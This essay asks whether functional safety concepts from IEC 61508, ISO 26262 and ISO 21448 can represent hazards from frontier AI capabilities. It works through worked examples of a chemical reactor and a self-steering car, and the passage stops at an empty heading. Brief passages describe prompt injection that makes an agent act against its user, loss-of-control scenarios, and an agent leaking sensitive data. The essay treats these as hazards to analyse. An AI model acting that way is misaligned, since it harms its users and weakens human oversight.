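# Hazards from faults and hazards from capable AI models: can functional safety represent both?

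## Hazards, faults and capabilities: the terms and the question

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for control and protection systems that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the brakes on a lift or the circuit that shuts down an overheating boiler. IEC 61508 is its general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Much of the work is finding out what could break and what would happen if it did.

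Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, raise a different kind of worry. Suppose a sensor in a car fails, the software mistakes the false signal for a bend in the road, and the car steers into a barrier. Now suppose someone building a weapon asks an AI model a technical question and gets a correct, clear answer. An investigator could trace the crash to the broken sensor, but might find that every part of the AI model had worked. Can the concepts and methods engineers developed for hazards like the first also describe hazards like the second?

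### Harm and where it comes from

The basic vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. Engineers usually call it Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

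A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard. The pan tipping over is a hazardous event, and a burn is the harm. The risk depends on how likely the burn is and how bad it would be. ISO/IEC also use "hazardous situation" for a circumstance that exposes someone or something to a hazard, such as a child being in the kitchen with the hot pan.

Nothing in that kitchen is broken, and the oil has to be hot to fry anything. None of the four definitions mentions a fault. The IEC (2013) vocabulary entry for "hazard" gives drowning, cutting and toxic hazards as examples, and water can drown someone without any defect. ISO/IEC hold that every product and system includes hazards, so "safety" can only mean freedom from risks that society does not tolerate.

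The probability half of risk has parts of its own. ISO/IEC make it depend on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Ladkin's *Definitions and Terminology* has an older and more compact definition, which goes back to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711: risk is the expected value of the severity of harm. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$, then

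$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

If a burn that means ten days in hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the risk is 0.01 hospital days a year. Ladkin warns against reading too much into such a number. Deaths and property damage need not share a unit, and an average can mislead when rare extreme events cause most of the damage. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) face an acute form of this problem in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which applies safety engineering to frontier AI. If the outcome is the end of humanity, its severity seems infinite, and so does the risk, however small the probability. The calculation then gives the same result for a well-protected model and an unprotected one.

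Definitions of "hazard" also vary in breadth. Ladkin defines a hazard as a condition or event, in a system or its surroundings, that substantially raises risk. Under a looser definition, a hazard is anything about the system that could combine with a plausible state of the surroundings to cause an accident. Ladkin objects that this would make a routine airline flight a hazard, because the aircraft might meet a storm. The same objection applies to AI. Under a broad enough definition, every capable model is a hazard in every use, so the label gives an engineer nothing specific to change.

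### Faults, failures and malfunctions

A fault is an abnormal condition in a component or program that can lead to a failure, such as a corroded battery contact in a smoke alarm. A failure is the loss of an item's ability to do what people require of it, as when the alarm stays silent during a fire. Malfunction is the wider term and covers any behaviour that departs from the design intent. A garage door that opens by itself is malfunctioning, even if it still opens and shuts when told to.

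Engineers define "fault" in different ways. The OPC Foundation, an industry group, reproduces the IEC 61508 definition of a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform a required function. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as the inability to perform a required function, which results from a failure or from a deficiency in an earlier stage such as specification or design. So a fault comes before a failure under the IEC 61508 definition but can follow one under Electropedia's.

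The usages all depend on a requirement that someone must have written, and this matters more here than their differences. Electropedia's *failure* (2017) defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required", and the definitions of fault also refer to a requirement. An accurate answer to the weapon builder's chemistry question is therefore a success if the developer requires only accuracy, but a failure if the developer also requires the model to refuse such questions.

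Safety engineers also consider harm that occurs without a failure. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety work has to cover the harm a system can do while it meets its specification. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane for a turn could do so and still cause a crash. The car therefore has a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Car engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for gaps in a specification or limits of performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken.

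### Dangerous capabilities and uplift

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do, or help someone do, something that can cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the candidates, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. It distinguishes capability from propensity, which is a system's tendency to use its capabilities, and treats the likelihood of harm as depending on propensity. That works for a system acting on its own, but when someone uses a model to help build a weapon, the person's propensity matters most. Deliberate misuse is the use of a system by someone who means to cause harm with it. Safety standards have long dealt with reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human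 behaviour.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the other means that person has. A model that only repeats information found in any library provides little uplift. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with the model and with a baseline such as the internet alone. The result depends on the person as well as the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an open debate about whether AI mainly makes people with expertise more efficient or lets novices do what they otherwise could not.

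Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a dangerous capability for harm. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs or outputs, and checking who gets access. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers did not need to find a fault in the models before adding these safeguards.

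Fitting capabilities into the older vocabulary takes some care. Feakins and colleagues adopt the Guide 51 definitions and then treat the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a hazardous event. They also liken "hazardous event" to "threat model", the AI safety researchers' term for an account of how a harm could come about. But a capability is a lasting property of a model, present whether or not anyone is typing, which makes "hazard" the better fit. The event is someone obtaining help that works. Bengio and colleagues make the fit harder from another side. Their glossary, which has no entry for "dangerous capability", defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a capability is neither. On the Guide 51 definitions the two opening events line up like this:

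| | The crash | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A car moving at speed | The model's ability to solve problems in weapon building |
| Hazardous situation | People in the car, with a barrier nearby | Someone who wants a weapon has access to the model |
| Hazardous event | The car leaves its lane | That person gets help that works |
| Harm | Injuries to the people in the car | Deaths and injuries in an attack |
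| Fault | A failed sensor | None, unless a safeguard should have blocked the answer |

Both columns have the same kind of entry in every row except the last, which covers probability. Engineers can count how often sensors fail, but the chance of an attack depends on what somebody decides to do.

### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups by how the harm arises. Misuse risks come from people who deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. Malfunction risks come from systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, as when AI changes the demand for workers. The weapon builder's question is a case of misuse, and the crash would be a malfunction.

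They describe the categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", since a single risk may cut across several. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) malfunction. The agent reads the page and acts against its user's wishes. Their section on manipulation comes under malicious use, but it also covers people growing dependent on AI, which can happen without anybody intending it.

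Loss of control is the most awkward case for an engineer used to looking for broken parts. In these scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, but they say it requires a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Such a system would be dangerous largely because of how much it can do, unlike a car with a failed sensor, which is dangerous because of something it can no longer do. Functional safety engineers therefore cannot address only malfunctions and leave capabilities to others.

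### Safety and security

Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with accidents and security engineers with adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by intention, defining safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), adopts a test based on the direction of harm, from the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under this test, safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security the harm the environment does to the system. The two tests agree on a failed sensor or a hacked database, but they disagree on someone who uses a model to build a weapon. The first test classes this as a security problem because the harm is intended, while the second classes it as a safety problem because the harm falls on people outside and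 the model is untouched. Khlaaf uses the direction test and concludes that safety frameworks may suit the harms of AI models better than threat modelling, a security technique for protecting a system from its surroundings. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues also counts malicious misuse under safety. The British government moved towards treating misuse as a security problem in February 2025, when, as Zhao recounts, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and made national security and criminal misuse central to its work.

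The label chosen for a hazard affects the methods used to analyse it. Security engineers expect an opponent who learns and tries again. Much of the arithmetic of functional safety relies on the assumption that faults, such as a worn bearing, are not aimed at the machine's weakest point.

### Three places where the limit could lie

The Guide 51 definition of "hazard" does not require a fault, which suggests that the word itself does not prevent functional safety from representing dangerous capabilities. In practice, the term has been used more narrowly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes traditional methods as defining a hazard as a potential source of harm "typically arising from component failure". The quoted phrase is not in Guide 51 and seems to reflect where engineers have usually looked for hazards.

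Another possibility is that the limit comes from the scope of particular standards. The scope statement of ISO 26262 excludes fire, toxicity, radiation and similar hazards unless malfunctioning behaviour of the vehicle's safety-related electronics directly causes them. Fire is still a hazard in the ordinary sense, but the committee left it for others to handle. A standard with a wider scope would remove this kind of limit.

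The remaining possibility is the techniques for finding hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. This analysis would miss the answer given to the weapon builder if no part had failed. Khlaaf adds that FMEA suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, while software failures come from the design.

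Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to prevent. In STPA, a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, one hazard is that an AI agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and the matching constraint is that it must not. The agent can send the data without any component failing. The example analysis takes its 18 hazards from a threat model assumed to exist already, so it is better evidence that STPA can express such hazards than that it can discover them.

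Which of these obstacles is real makes a practical difference, because a bad definition needs a new concept, a narrow scope needs another standard, and a blind technique needs a different tool. Nine cases put them to the test, from a chemical reactor to the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, with the same four questions for each:

1. Where does the hazard lie? It might be in a material, in a malfunction, or in what a model can do.
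2. Do deliberate acts count, or does the method cover only accidents and predictable carelessness?
3. What can anyone put a probability on? A valve has a failure record, and a person's decision to attack usually does not.
4. What reduces the risk? ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail and that people can get round them. A filter on a model's answers is a guard in this sense. Building the model without the dangerous ability would be closer to inherently safe design.

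## A chemical reactor under IEC 61508

A reactor that holds a heat-producing reaction is the simplest of the nine cases. It is also close to the origins of IEC 61508, which Fowler traces to the process industries in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (2022). Ladkin uses a reactor of this kind as the running example in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter on attacks against industrial control systems.

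Such a reaction can run away. As a rough rule, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C rise, while the heat a cooling jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between reactor and coolant. Suppose a reactor runs at 60 °C with coolant at 20 °C, and the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction makes it. If the temperature climbs to 80 °C and nobody adjusts anything, the reaction makes about four times as much heat but the jacket removes only one and a half times as much. The temperature then rises faster and faster until the chemicals run out, somebody intervenes or the vessel bursts.

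### The equipment, its controls and its protection

Engineers who apply IEC 61508 start with the "equipment under control", which for a chemical reactor means the vessel, its contents, and the pipes and pumps that serve it. Part 4 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines the term broadly as equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant for manufacturing, transport, medical or other activities. Fowler argues that even the flow of aircraft through a stretch of airspace could qualify, and adds that the essential property of any equipment under control is that it is "inherently hazardous".

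The control system makes the equipment run the way its operators want. In the reactor, this is the computer that adjusts the coolant and the inflow of chemicals to hold the temperature at 60 °C.

The safety function is separate from the control system because the control system may itself cause the runaway. In Ladkin's example, temperature sensors feed an electronic system that acts only when the reactor gets too hot, so it may do nothing for years. When it acts, it shuts off the inflow and opens vents so that the product can expand into a larger space and the pressure drops. If both systems relied on one thermometer, and it stuck at 60 °C, the control system would go on feeding the reaction and the safety function would never act.

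Under IEC 61508, engineers first estimate the risk from the equipment and its control system without the safety function, then use that estimate to decide how much protection to add. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on the safety-related systems and other protective measures working correctly. A blast wall around the reactor would also make people safer, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not have to perform a function at the critical moment.

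### A hazard with nothing broken

IEC 61508 takes its definition of a hazard from Guide 51 and adds a note that the term covers both dangers that act quickly, such as fire and explosion, and those that damage health over a long time, such as a toxic release. In the reactor, the source of harm is the chemical energy in the vessel. This energy is present even when every sensor, valve and line of code is working, so repairing faults would not reduce it. Only a change to the process would, such as keeping less reactant in the vessel at any one time.

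Faults matter as triggers, such as when a cooling pump stops or an inlet valve sticks open. But a trigger does not have to be a fault. An operator who misreads a recipe could load twice the right amount into a reactor that is working properly.

Faults also matter when they disable the protection. If a runaway reaction starts and the vents are stuck shut, the vessel may burst. The safety function can also cause harm by acting when it should not. Vents that open when there is no runaway might release toxic vapour, a danger that did not exist before they were installed. The standard's clause on hazard analysis includes a note that engineers should consider this.

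Engineers do not always identify the chemicals as the hazard, though. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes hazards as situations that come before harm, often system states and sometimes events, and gives the example of a reactor temperature at a hazardous level. Such a temperature exists only after a disturbance. The definition allows engineers to list either the chemicals or "high temperature", but listing "high temperature" makes hazards look like things that happen when something goes wrong. Engineers can then overlook the stored energy and the option of storing less of it.

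### Random and systematic failures

The standard has a reputation for focusing on faults, and its detailed requirements match that reputation, though its definition of a hazard does not. Once engineers have identified the hazards and decided how much protection the reactor needs, most of the remaining work concerns how that protection could fail.

IEC 61508 divides these failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure comes from physical deterioration and happens at an unpredictable time, as when a relay contact welds shut after years of use. A manufacturer with records from thousands of relays can still estimate how many will fail in a year.

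A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation or maintenance. Suppose a programmer wants the safety function to act at 90 °C but enters the limit in Fahrenheit, as 194, while the sensor reports in Celsius. The safety function will not act until the sensor reads 194 °C. Every copy of the program will do this every time until someone corrects the error, even on a new circuit board.

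IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard deals with them through requirements, based on industry experience and judgement, for how people specify, design, check and maintain the system. A team that meets all the requirements for a safety function may claim to have reached the function's numerical target. That claim rests partly on hardware calculations and partly on confidence in how people did their work.

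If a reactor's vents are intact but too narrow for a violent reaction, the specification was wrong, and an engineer can treat the shortfall as a systematic fault. The method therefore covers much more than broken parts, but it still assumes that someone has identified the hazard and specified what the protection must do about it.

### From a tolerable rate to a failure probability

Suppose the plant's engineers expect one runaway every ten years (0.1 a year) with the control system running but no safety function in place. Suppose also that the tolerable rate of bursts is one every 5,000 years (0.0002 a year).

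That second number depends on what society will tolerate, so a study of the reactor alone cannot supply it. *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (Ladkin, 2019) reports a benchmark from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of a one-in-a-million added chance of death a year. A burst rate of 0.0002 a year would meet it for a worker with a 1 in 200 chance of dying in a burst, perhaps because they are rarely near the vessel. For someone who sits beside it all day, the rate would have to be much lower.

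The safety function must stop all but a small share of runaways from becoming bursts. That share is the permitted probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not act when the reactor needs it:

$$\frac{0.0002 \text{ bursts per year}}{0.1 \text{ runaways per year}} = 0.002$$

The function may fail in at most one of every 500 runaways. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), which Fowler reproduces. The right-hand column applies them to this reactor.

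| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Bursts per year, with 0.1 runaways |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |

The target of 0.002 falls in SIL 2. The bands are wide, and a function at the weak end of SIL 2 would allow almost five times the tolerable rate of bursts, so engineers need the number as well as the level. The level applies to the whole safety function, which here runs from the temperature sensor to the vents. Fowler points out that, according to the standard's own notes, a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component".

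These bands apply to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard sets a target for dangerous failures per hour.

#### What the hardware can deliver

Suppose the safety function has a single channel, with one sensor, one controller, one set of valves and no backup. The channel fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$ of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or about once in 285 years. These failures are hidden. The sensor still shows a normal temperature, and nobody notices the fault until a test or a runaway.

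Technicians test the whole chain once a year, so the interval $T$ is 8,760 hours. At a time $t$ after a good test, the chance that the function has already failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. A runaway could come at any point in the year, so engineers take the average over the interval:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{4 \times 10^{-7} \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.00175$$

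The chance that the protection has failed rises from zero just after a test to 0.0035 just before the next, so it averages 0.00175. With 0.1 runaways a year, we expect 0.000175 bursts a year, or one in about 5,700 years, so the design meets the target.

The margin is small. If the plant starts testing every two years to save money, the average doubles to 0.0035. That is still within SIL 2, but the burst rate rises to 0.00035 a year, well over the tolerable figure.

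#### What the formula takes for granted

The formula's accuracy depends on several assumptions. It treats the failure rate as constant, so a ten-year-old valve is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. It also assumes that each test finds every hidden failure, and that repairs take negligible time and leave the equipment as good as new. A test that checks the electronics but never moves the vents would miss the failures that matter most.

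It also assumes that runaways and protection failures are unrelated. A fire that stops the cooling pump might also burn through the cable to the vents, so the protection would be most likely to fail when a runaway occurs.

With a second, identical channel, either could stop a runaway. If the two failed independently, the average probability of failure on demand would be about $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or 0.000004, but a Fahrenheit mistake in their shared program would disable both together. IEC sets a floor of 0.00001 on the target for any single safety-related system working in this mode, and notes that a single system may contain more than one channel. The floor is the lowest figure the committee thought achievable for relatively complex systems, and it applies even when the calculation gives a lower one.

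Nor does a hardware failure rate show whether the protection is strong enough when it works. Fowler makes this the main complaint against safety practice in rail and air traffic management, where some standards dwell on the reliability of protective systems and neglect how much risk those systems could remove. Fowler starts from the reduction a safety function would achieve if it never failed, and subtracts what failures take away:

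$$\Delta R_{\text{actual}} = \Delta R_{\text{max}} - \Delta R_{\text{loss}} - \Delta R_{\text{corrupt}}$$

The loss term covers protection that does not act, and the corrupt term covers protection that acts wrongly. Suppose the reactor's vents are too narrow for the most violent one per cent of runaways. Even if the hardware never failed, the reactor would burst 0.001 times a year, five times the tolerable rate. Halving $\lambda$ twice would barely change the total.

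On Fowler's reading, the target of 0.002 has to cover protection that does nothing, protection that acts but is too weak, and protection that acts wrongly. The hardware in this example already accounts for 0.00175 of that target.

### Deliberate acts and clause 7.4.2.3

Ladkin's chapter describes three ways an intruder or malicious software could defeat a safety analysis. The first is to create the dangerous condition directly, by letting more reactant into the vessel. The second is to make the condition more frequent. If engineers expected high temperatures no more than once a year and an intruder causes them every day, the vessel may wear out early and the analysis no longer holds. The third is to disable the safety function, by blocking its sensor signals or changing its program so that it skips a step.

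The arithmetic works badly for the reactor when runaways are frequent or deliberate. If a runaway happened every day, the first one after a hidden failure would become a burst, so bursts would occur about as often as the hardware fails. That is 0.0035 times a year, some 17 times the tolerable rate. An intruder who disables the protection before starting a runaway makes things worse still, because the probability of failure on demand is then 1. The figure of 0.00175 was correct for relays and valves, but it doesn't apply to this intruder's actions. Ladkin has also argued against assigning probabilities to attacks at all, a dispute that matters most in the later case of an AI-assisted biological attack.

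IEC 61508 addresses such acts, although its treatment of them changed between editions. In the first edition, from the late 1990s, clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1 required engineers to determine the hazards of the equipment and its control system under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including fault conditions and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ladkin explains that "misuse" was a poor fit for computer attacks because misuse has to result from predictable human behaviour, and finding a way into a control system can take skilled people months or years.

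The second edition, from 2010, widened the list to "fault conditions, reasonably foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action". This is the most important phrase in the standard for deciding whether functional safety can represent deliberate harm. The hazard analysis must now include someone who wants to burst the reactor, as well as the stuck valve and the careless operator. An engineer who leaves out sabotage because nothing has failed, or because site security is responsible for it, has not met the clause's requirements.

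#### What has to follow

If the analysis identifies malevolent action as reasonably foreseeable, then under the clause a security threats analysis "should be carried out". If the threats analysis finds any threats, clause 7.5.2.2 recommends a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a team could list sabotage as a hazard, skip both analyses and still conform.

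Ladkin's more serious objection is that, under the standard, the security requirements need not address the threats the team found, and the finished system need not meet those requirements. Engineers also disagree about what a "security threats analysis" is. A team could stop after documenting the threat from an intruder, whereas the process for a stuck valve continues from the hazard to a numerical target and then to a tested safety function.

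This has legal consequences, because the HSE has for about two decades used conformity with IEC 61508 as a guide when deciding whether to take action against a company after an accident. Ladkin argues that a company's legal duty of care requires it to look for hazards from computer attacks and to act on them. The standard requires companies only to look for them.

The word "foreseeable" is also hard to apply. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, had infected the control systems of an Iranian nuclear centrifuge plant. Ladkin asks whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen such an attack in 2009, and thinks many people would say no. After 2010 such an attack was foreseeable, though perhaps not for a small company whose few centrifuges are of no interest to any government. Triton, a later piece of malware, had been used more than once by 2019, yet Ladkin reports a common view in industry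 that nothing can stop an attack of that kind. Ladkin substantially disagrees. If the industry view were right, the clause would require engineers to identify a hazard they could not reduce.

IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, would cover a reactor like this one and already had a stronger rule. Its 2016 edition, quoted in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, states that a security risk assessment "shall be carried out" on the protective systems, and that their design shall be resilient against the risks the assessment identifies. Ladkin still objects that the standard requires control of access to sensitive systems but gives no guidance on who should have it.

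In the chapter, Ladkin tests both standards against weaknesses that researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, had found in nuclear power plants. Operators had charged their phones from USB ports in control rooms, and in 1992 a contractor working remotely had accidentally loaded malicious software into a control system. Ladkin concludes that the measures in the two standards would not have eliminated any of the weaknesses.

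### The third edition

A third edition has not yet appeared. IEC (2026) lists voting on Part 1 as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Ladkin describes two rival proposals from the preceding years for how the committee could treat deliberate acts. Ladkin's own would have changed each "should" to "shall", replaced the vague terms for analysis, and required that the finished system meet its security requirements. The other would have removed malevolent action from the hazard analysis. Its supporters argued that safety and security are different qualities and belong in different documents. Ladkin suspects that the way companies organize their departments also played a part, because safety departments employ specialist engineers while security departments have traditionally looked after fences, locks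 and guard dogs.

The scope of IEC's 2025 draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, still requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of a system's life. The next item in the scope excludes the precautions that may be needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging functional safety.

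The 2025 draft did add a sentence calling it "essential" to take protective measures once an assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk. That comes close to what Ladkin wanted, but it lacks the word "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard, and IEC's 2026 scope summary does not repeat the sentence. The summary confines the security requirements to hazard and risk analysis, under clause 7.4.2.3, and refers readers to other documents for the rest. It recommends IEC TR 63069, a report on coordinating safety and security, among others. *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (Thomas, 2020) calls that report a misleading guide to what safety-critical digital systems need. The standard therefore still requires sabotage to be considered, but the duty to act on it remains mostly outside the standard.

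The new edition's scope also mentions artificial intelligence for the first time, as a possible component of the protection. The IEC draft sorts AI software into three classes, according to how far existing functional safety methods can be applied to it. It covers the most tractable class directly and the middle class with extra requirements from another document. For the remaining class, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. These rules would help an engineer who wants to use a neural network to monitor the reactor's temperature. They do not put an AI model in the reactor's place, as the thing that needs protection around it, and treat its safeguards as the safety functions.

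## A self-steering car under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Under IEC 61508, the chemicals in a reactor count as a hazard even when everything works. The car industry's version of that standard, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), defines a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source of harm that comes from the malfunctioning behaviour of an "item". An item is a function of the whole vehicle, such as keeping it in its lane. By this definition, a car whose electronics all work contains no hazard, even at high speed.

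The scope is just as narrow, since fire, toxicity and similar hazards count only when a malfunction directly causes them. ISO 26262 covers toxic gas escaping from an electric car's battery if faulty charging software overcharged the battery, but not if a crash tore it open.

ISO 26262 also excludes "nominal performance", which is how well the electronics work when they have no faults. The exclusion dates from the first edition, which named brakes and adaptive cruise control among the systems that may have their own performance standards (ISO, 2011). ISO 26262 therefore covers a brake controller that fails to respond to the pedal, but not the stopping distance of brakes that work properly.

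### A limited duty for electronics

*Newsletter 03/2021* (Warmuth, 2021) points out that carmakers were building safe cars with electronics long before ISO 26262 was published in 2011. They had not necessarily needed a design process that extended through the whole supply chain to the chipmakers. As cars came to use more software, ISO saw a growing risk from both random hardware failures and systematic failures. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) describes ISO 26262 as the first comprehensive standard for safety-related car electronics and software.

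A duty limited to malfunctions suits a supply chain. One company may make the steering motor, another its chip and a third the software. Each can check its own product against a specification, but none could promise that the finished car will never hurt anyone.

Other standards cover many of the remaining dangers, and ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, lists some of them (ISO, 2022). IEC 60825 covers eye damage from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's security. This left a gap for harm that electronics could do while meeting their specification. The gap was probably small while a driver watched the road, but it grew once cars began to steer themselves.

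### How engineers rate unintended steering

Suppose a car is steering itself down the middle of a motorway lane at 120 km/h when a software fault makes it turn sharply left. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) reports the ISO 26262 analysis of a generic system of this kind, done for the US road safety agency.

They began with the system's functions and worked out how each could go wrong. The function that calculates how much steering the car needs could call for too little steering, steer in the wrong direction, or steer when the car was already on its path. They grouped the consequences into five hazards for the whole vehicle. The sharp left turn falls under "excessive lateral adjustment", in which the car steers too much and leaves its lane or the road.

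Engineers then rate the hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest and highest class | The sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries | S3, because the car could hit a barrier at motorway speed |
| Exposure | E0, incredible, to E4, high probability | E4, because driving fast on divided highways takes up more than 10% of operating time |
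| Controllability | C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control | C3, because the driver has almost no time to correct the turn |

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The rating does not depend on how often the fault itself occurs.

The three classes determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. ISO lists the combinations in a table, which can be reproduced by adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. The sharp left turn scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, the only combination that reaches D. *Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)* (Ito, 2016) gives the same three ratings to malfunctions of electric power steering at the manufacturer JTEKT.

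Becker and colleagues gave the hazard of too little steering a B if the driver was paying attention and a D if not. Too much steering got a D even with an attentive driver. They cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h, the car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and more than 330 metres in 10 seconds.

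A rating of D sets how much work engineers must do to keep the fault rare or harmless. Part of that work resembles the reactor calculation. Ito describes combining the failure rate of each electronic component with the share of its failures that built-in checks catch. In simplified form, if component $i$ fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda_i$ and the checks catch a share $c_i$ of those failures in time, the remaining rate is

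$$\lambda_{\text{remaining}} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i (1 - c_i)$$

If a circuit fails 100 times in a billion hours and checks catch 99% of the failures, one failure in a billion hours goes uncaught. Becker and colleagues listed 211 potential faults across the lane-centring system and the systems connected to it, including broken connections and crashed firmware.

Two features of the ratings would cause problems outside cars. S3, the highest severity rating, covers any fatal injury, so a hazard that could kill thousands of people would rate no higher than one that could kill a single driver. Controllability depends on somebody being able to step in. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance on rating it for highly automated cars, some of which may have no steering wheel, and gave them all C3.

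### A pedestrian the camera misses

Now suppose every component of the car works. The sun is low, and a woman in a pale coat is crossing the road, pushing a bicycle with a large box on it. The camera records the scene correctly, but the software that identifies objects classifies her as part of the roadside, and the car does not brake.

The car would still hit her even if every $\lambda_i$ in the formula were zero. The software may even be as accurate as its specification requires, since no specification for such software can require it to recognise everyone every time. ISO 26262 defines hazards as caused by malfunctions, so without a malfunction there is no hazard in its sense. According to ISO's summary, the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

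ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. Published as a provisional specification in January 2019 and as a full standard in June 2022, it covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO wrote it for systems that depend on sensors and complex algorithms to understand their surroundings, and notes that SOTIF is particularly relevant to machine learning. Its definition of "hazard" replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so the source of harm is hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whether or not anything is broken.

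The problem is common, at least in testing. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an analysis of disengagements, the moments when a test car's automated driving ends early. Faults accounted for 14% of them and functional insufficiencies for 69%. A disengagement is not a crash, and test cars are less mature than cars on sale, so the proportions among real accidents could be quite different.

ISO divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for. One of ISO's examples is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. The car's failure to detect the pedestrian would come from an insufficiency of specification if nobody had specified that it must recognise people pushing loaded bicycles. It would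 come from a performance insufficiency if somebody had specified this but the software could not do it against a low sun.

ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, just as an engineer working under IEC 61508 could treat a reactor's undersized vents as one. It keeps the two categories separate because they need different measures. For example, rewriting code will not help if the code is correct and the camera cannot see far enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points to a drawback of this separation, since engineers must keep the activities and documents of two frameworks consistent. Sensor noise is also hard to assign to either framework, because it can disrupt a safety concept written under ISO 26262 without being a fault.

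### Triggering conditions and unknown scenarios

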